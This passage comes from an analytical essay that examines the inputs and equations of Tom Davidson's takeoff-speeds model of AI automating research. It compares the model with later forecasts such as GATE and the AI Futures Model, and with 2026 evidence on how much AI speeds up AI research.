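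The right value of ρ also depends on what new tasks arise, because the model has a fixed list of tasks while real research keeps producing new ones. The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests lowering ρ if many of the new tasks will need people, and raising it if AI will mostly find new uses for the work it already does well.

### Do experiments hold back software research?

A million AI researchers may have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them on. The model's documentation is inconsistent about whether it includes this problem. Davidson writes in his summary that computing power for experiments plays the same role in software research as machines do in the rest of the economy. In the main text of the *Takeoff speeds report*, physical compute likewise does a constant fraction of the tasks. But according to one of the report's footnotes, the simulation omits bottlenecks from experiments,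 and another footnote puts the share of software tasks done by capital at zero. That zero may cover only ordinary equipment. The footnote about experiments does contradict the main text, and is probably left over from an earlier version, since the report still has to-do notes in it. The safer reading is that the model does include experiments, but that the limit loosens as the world's stock of chips grows.

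Epoch AI later argued that a shortage of compute could stop software progress from running away on its own. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the argument and responds to it. Epoch AI cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4 between labour and capital. If ρ is the same between AI researchers and compute, and the two are weighted equally, unlimited researchers using today's chips could make software progress at most 2^(1/0.4), or about six, times faster. Economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum speed-up between about 2 and 100 times.

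Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI. Most of them come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas AI could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure what happens when a firm gets more workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. Over longer periods, businesses reorganise around whatever they have plenty of, which moves ρ closer to zero. AI systems doing research might reorganise this way in days or weeks.

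A more specific reply is that research needs experiments, not compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could say that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs count, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. But training runs have grown much faster than the global supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer and fewer of these experiments over the past decade. If they were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought argues that it didn't. This track record seems to be the best evidence on either side, because it comes from AI research rather than factories.

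Forethought also finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, because unlimited researchers could do so much to design better experiments or stop bad ones early. This view is mostly intuition, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic can accept the low ceiling. Forethought concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, but still gives only a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

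The dispute matters less for takeoff as Davidson defines it than the difference between these ceilings suggests. Under Forethought's formula, ten times as much research labour with the same compute makes progress 2.4 times faster if ρ is −0.4 and 3.2 times faster if ρ is 0. A thousand times as much labour makes it 4.9 and 32 times faster, respectively. So the two sides disagree mainly about the last part of takeoff and what follows it.

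(This ρ is also not quite the one in the ranking, which describes how far automated tasks can make up for human ones. Davidson's guess that unlimited AGIs would speed up hardware research a hundredfold, with machines doing 30% of the tasks, implies a ρ of about −0.26 between thinking and equipment. It would be a mistake to type an estimate of one into the box for the other.)

### How much easier is AI research to automate?

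In the model, automating AI research takes slightly less training compute than automating the wider economy. Davidson suggests, for example, that AI able to automate 20% of all cognitive tasks might already have automated 40% of research tasks. By the formula above, with ρ at −0.5, research would then run 1.7 to 4.6 times as fast at the start of takeoff, instead of 1.25 to 2 times.

Takeoff is shorter as a result, and AGI comes sooner because progress before takeoff is also faster. A narrow gap also shortens takeoff, but it delays AGI.

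This input concerns how much training compute an AI needs before it can readily do the work, where "readily" means that an organisation could make the necessary changes within a year. The model ignores any further delay before companies use the AI. Davidson reasonably argues that AI will at least reach research sooner, because AI developers and chip makers can use it internally, without winning over wary customers, and face fewer regulations when they do. Evidence of quick adoption in AI companies is slightly relevant to whether they could make the changes within a year, but it isn't enough to set this input high.

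### Letting AI think for longer

The last input on the list limits how far extra thinking time can replace a larger training run. This trade-off shortens the best-guess timeline by five years, roughly as expected. In the toy calculation without automation, effective compute grows by about 0.4 OOMs a year, so saving 2 OOMs, the middle of Davidson's guessed range, saves five years.

The exchange rate between training compute and running compute is uncertain. In one of Davidson's examples, an AI makes up for a training run ten times too small by thinking for 100 times as long. In another, a run 100 times too small requires only 100 times as much running compute. But if there is enough compute to run ten trillion AGIs, developers could cut training compute by a factor of 100 at either rate. The important input is then the point at which more thinking stops helping, which is why the ranking includes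 the cap on the trade-off.

Software research benefits most, because so few people do it. Replacing tens of thousands of specialists leaves far more computing power per worker replaced than replacing everyone with an office job. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson notes that AI can therefore fully automate software research much earlier when the model includes the trade-off. Raising the cap thus also makes AI research easier to automate relative to other work, even if the user doesn't change the input that sets this difference directly.

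## Whether the ranking and the conclusions hold up

Davidson and Epoch AI varied one input at a time and kept the equations fixed. People who disagree with Davidson usually want to change several inputs at once, and some would also change the equations.

### Changing several inputs together

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put his own values into the playground when the model came out. He cut AGI training requirements from 1e36 FLOP to 3e29, doubled the returns to software to 2.5, and narrowed the gap from 10,000 to 100. In his run, AI can automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway progress begins in mid-2028. The playground's best-guess run doesn't reach full automation until about 2040.

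Kokotajlo called the last two changes optional, but anyone who accepts his training requirement more or less has to narrow the gap. With the original gap, AI would be able to do 20% of the world's cognitive work at 3e25 FLOP. OpenAI used roughly that much compute to train GPT-4, which could not do that much of the work. Narrowing the gap delays AGI if nothing else changes, whereas his other two changes bring it forward. Most of the 12 years must come from the lower training requirement, since doubling the returns to software accounts for only about three.

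An analyst who updated the model in early 2025 changed two other inputs. Newer Epoch AI data showed effective compute growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original playground. The analyst also guessed that the best AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied that AGI would need about 2e32 FLOP.

| Change to the 2023 best guess | Full automation |
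|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The two changes save a total of about 13 years when made separately, but only 11 or 12 when made together, because faster growth saves less time when less growth is needed. Training requirements still have the largest effect, but the growth rates before wake-up come fairly close. Those growth rates aren't among the seven inputs in the published ranking, which is about takeoff length.

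(The analyst described the newer growth rate as five times faster. That compares 12 with 2.5, but growth compounds. In orders of magnitude, the rate went from 0.4 a year to 1.08, which is 2.7 times faster.)

### The curve of task difficulty

The code draws a curve linking training compute to the share of tasks AI can do, using the training requirement and u, the seventh root of the gap. It divides the requirement by u⁴ to get the threshold for 50% of tasks, by u⁷ for 20%, by u^8.5 for 10% and by u^9.5 for 5%. Automation begins at the requirement divided by u^10.5. The code connects these points with straight lines on a logarithmic scale.

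Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need much more training than they had thought, perhaps because AI must learn them by long trial and error, as AlphaStar learned StarCraft. Their view of the easier tasks hasn't changed, so they raise the training requirement to 1e39 FLOP and the gap to 1e7, which keeps the 20% threshold at 1e32 FLOP.

| Share of tasks | Best guess (1e36, gap 1e4) | Harder AGI (1e39, gap 1e7) | Harder AGI, alternative curve |
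|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1e36 | 1e39 | 1e39 |
| 50% | 5e33 | 1e35 | 5e36 |
| 20% | 1e32 | 1e32 | 1e32 |
| 10% | 1.4e31 | 3.2e30 | 1.4e31 |
| 5% | 3.7e30 | 3.2e29 | 3.7e30 |
| Start of automation | 1e30 | 3.2e28 | 1e30 |

Because the *hardest* tasks turned out to be harder, the 5% threshold falls about twelvefold. Wake-up and the resulting speed-up in investment therefore come about 2.5 years sooner.

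The critic who found this problem wrote the alternative curve in the last column. It fixes the thresholds below 20% as fractions of the 20% threshold, so changing the estimate for hard tasks no longer affects wake-up. Takeoff then lasts 11 years instead of 8.6. But the bottom of the curve can't fully explain the extra 2.4 years, because the alternative also makes the 50% threshold about 50 times harder to reach, so AI spends longer on the first half of the tasks, when it contributes least to research.

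The curve can also mislead in the other direction. Someone might think that once AI can do 20% of tasks, an algorithmic trick will be enough for the rest. They would keep the 20% threshold at 1e32 and shrink the gap almost to nothing. Davidson's curve then moves the requirements for all the easier tasks close to 1e32, so wake-up comes three years later and AGI only a little over a year earlier. On the alternative curve, wake-up doesn't move and AGI comes 3.4 years earlier. Takeoff lasts less than a year on both curves.

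Davidson replied that if tasks are bunched together above the 20% threshold, they are probably more bunched together below it too. That seems right as a tendency, but the code makes it an exact rule. The rule also doesn't match Davidson's stated view that going from about 1% of tasks to 20% takes roughly as large an increase in compute as going from 20% to 100%, or larger. His best-guess curve spans only 2 orders of magnitude of compute below the 20% threshold and 4 above it. When the critic adjusted the alternative curve to fit Davidson's stated view, AGI came a little over two years sooner.

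### When a slower takeoff comes with later AGI

One of Davidson's main conclusions is that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI. He offers this conclusion even to people who don't accept the rest of his framework. It holds in the model when a wider gap causes the slower takeoff. The critic objects that, in the real world, whatever slows takeoff might delay AGI for other reasons.

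Suppose organisations struggle to use AI for anything beyond the easiest tasks. Someone who learns this might widen the gap to 1e7. They might also lower ρ in research from −0.5 to −1.25, because plentiful AI work would do less to make up for scarce human work. And they might switch off the training–runtime trade-off, reasoning that nobody would pay for AI that needs a lot of expensive thinking time. With these three changes, and the training requirement still at 1e36 FLOP, takeoff is slower and AGI also comes later.

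The last change may be enough to produce this result without the second. By the earlier rough calculation, widening the gap by 3 OOMs brings AGI forward by just under four years, and losing the trade-off delays it by about five. Losing the trade-off is also the least convincing of the three changes, now that AI companies sell models that think for longer before they answer. Still, the critic is right that Davidson needed to argue that the causes of slow takeoff are independent of the causes of late AGI, and he didn't. His rule works for someone who expects a slow takeoff only because some tasks are much harder than others, but not for someone who expects it because of bottlenecks.

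Davidson also concluded that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop. The critic imagines that AI quickly learns the easy tasks but there is little good training data for the others. Investors lose interest, and takeoff is slow even though AGI doesn't need an extraordinary amount of compute. The FTM can't produce this scenario because its simulated investment never responds to disappointing returns.

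Davidson accepts that leaving out firms' incentives to invest is "a significant weakness". He is less worried about leaving out the time displaced workers take to move to other tasks. This delay would slow takeoff, but he expects it to matter mostly in the wider economy, where AI might replace every truck driver. In AI research, he expects AI to take over parts of jobs, and takeoff depends mainly on research. He has since argued, in a September 2026 article listed on Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page, that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent one.

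### What matters most in later models

Epoch AI's later model, GATE (2025), is the closest in design to Davidson's. Like his, it starts from the compute needed to train AGI and the share of tasks that AI can do with less compute, so these inputs are broadly comparable between the two. Its median settings give AGI in 2034. GATE also includes some of what Davidson left out, because in the model money earned from AI automation funds more chip factories.

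Ryan Greenblatt, whose review Epoch AI published as *Comments from Ryan*, thought GATE handled this part better than earlier models did, but he was much less happy with how it handled the end of takeoff. He thought GATE's assumptions effectively ignore AI that works faster or better than people, and even its 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than the takeoff he considered most likely. He disagreed mostly with the equations, and suspected that no choice of inputs would fix the problem. He also couldn't find any split between the compute used for experiments and the compute used for training and running AI, although he believed experiments took the larger share. He couldn't tell how important many of GATE's extra details were, which makes it hard to say which inputs dominate.

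Davidson's 2025 model of a software intelligence explosion, written with Tom Houlden, begins where the FTM's takeoff is nearly over. AI can already do all AI research, and the question is how far software can improve without more chips. AGI training requirements and the gap therefore drop out. Three others replace them:

- how much full automation speeds up research at first
- the returns to software, r
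- how far algorithms can improve before they reach a limit

Davidson considers r hugely important. It could start above 1 and later fall below it, because ten years of progress at recent rates would mean about 10 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, which is very large by the standards of most technologies. This r covers new abilities as well as efficiency, so it shouldn't be entered in the playground unchanged. The distance to the limit is the least certain of the three. Davidson asked people with relevant expertise to guess some of the possible gains, and after a critic objected, he added a warning that the estimate involves "a fair amount of guesswork".

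The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model bases its estimate of how much compute AI needs on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time a human would take, rather than on brains. The measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The forecasters extend the trend in task length until AI qualifies as an "automated coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The effective compute at that point is the model's training requirement. This requirement applies to coding, so it isn't a substitute for Davidson's 1e36.

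The automated coder's arrival date depends heavily on the shape of the task-length trend. With Kokotajlo's settings, it arrives in 2029 if each doubling of task length comes faster than the last, and in 2034 if the doublings keep a steady pace. After that, the most important factor is "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the median case with the settings of Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, better taste alone isn't enough for runaway progress, because each doubling of AI's boost to research takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of his runs, the doublings speed up instead. Checking whether the doublings speed up is roughly equivalent to checking whether r is above 1, but the numbers aren't interchangeable.

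Comparing the new model with the group's previous one, from April 2025, helps separate the effect of changing inputs from the effect of changing structure. At median settings, the new model reaches a similar coding milestone five years later than the previous one. New input estimates account for about one of those years, and slower projected growth in compute and staff accounts for another. The other three come from modeling the benefit of partly automated research more pessimistically and from including the compute that experiments need.

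The new model also tends to give faster takeoffs when AGI comes sooner, because some of its inputs make AI more useful to research both before and after full automation of coding. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right. In Davidson's model, changing the gap alone gives slower takeoffs when AGI comes sooner.

The forecasts moved again in 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what task length an automated coder needs, or whether any finite length would be enough. By August they had added two other ways to set the training requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up software engineers. So the training requirement is still a leading source of uncertainty,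 even in a model that estimates it quite differently.

### The 2023 inputs against late 2026

Some of the growth rates in Davidson's inputs have turned out to be too low. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every 2.5 years, but Epoch AI later estimated that it tripled every year. His inputs imply that spending on the largest training run grows about 1.9-fold a year before wake-up, but the later estimate was about 2.5-fold. Investment after wake-up matters less for takeoff. In the early-2025 update, raising the growth of global chip spending from 19% to 40% a year shortened takeoff by only four months.

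Faster progress in algorithms isn't enough to determine r, because nobody knows exactly how fast research inputs have grown. The early-2025 update left r at 1.25 and assumed that inputs grew 140% a year, which gives the observed threefold annual gain. If inputs grew only 60% a year, the same gain would require an r of about 2.3 (ignoring the parallelisation penalty).

The compute needed to train AGI is easier to narrow down than it was in 2023, though only with rough arithmetic. The same update put the best AI of late 2024 at about 1e27 effective FLOP, relative to 2022 algorithms. Two more years of growth at 12-fold a year would bring that to about 1e29, still a tenth of the compute at which automation starts on Davidson's best-guess curve.

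By late 2026, AI was clearly contributing significantly to AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The update's forecasters now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown.

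The FTM's formulas can convert this speed-up into a share of research tasks automated. With λ at 0.7, progress that is 1.7 times as fast takes about 2.1 times as much research effort. With ρ at −0.5, AI must have automated between 22% and 53% of tasks to supply that effort. METR's full range widens this to between 10% and 72%.

The companies' own measurements also suggest a substantial share, but neither company measured the share of tasks that AI could readily automate, which is the input the FTM requires. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research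 tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This is a success rate on tasks that people chose to hand over, so it doesn't mean that the agents automated 46% of the work.

Even so, 1e36 FLOP with a gap of 10,000 now looks too high. Kokotajlo's 3e29 with a gap of 100 is probably too low, since it implies that AI with 1e29 effective FLOP could already do about 80% of tasks. His date of 2028 may still turn out to be right, but if so, it will be partly because compute grew faster than the playground assumed, which offset his underestimate of how much AGI needed.

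If 1e29 is roughly where AI can do 20% of research tasks, the training requirement for the rest depends on the gap:

| Gap | Compute to automate all research tasks |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1e31 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 1e33 FLOP |
| 10 million | 1e36 FLOP |

A user can therefore keep the 1e36 requirement only by accepting a gap of about 7 OOMs. When observation fixes the lower threshold, a wider gap makes takeoff longer and AGI later. It brings AGI forward only if the requirement for AGI is held fixed instead. Each extra OOM would take about 11 months at 12-fold annual growth, before any further help from AI, compared with 2.5 years in the toy calculation. A very wide gap would take longer per OOM, because spending on training runs was expected in the early-2025 update to become hard to sustain after about 2030.

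The new evidence does little to settle how wide the gap is. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. This suggests a wide gap, because some tasks are much harder for AI than others even within one company's research. But Anthropic's jump from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests that many research tasks are close together in difficulty. The gap is narrow if Davidson is right that tasks bunched together early on are likely to be bunched together later, but if his critic is right, we can infer very little about the rest of the work from progress on the first quarter.
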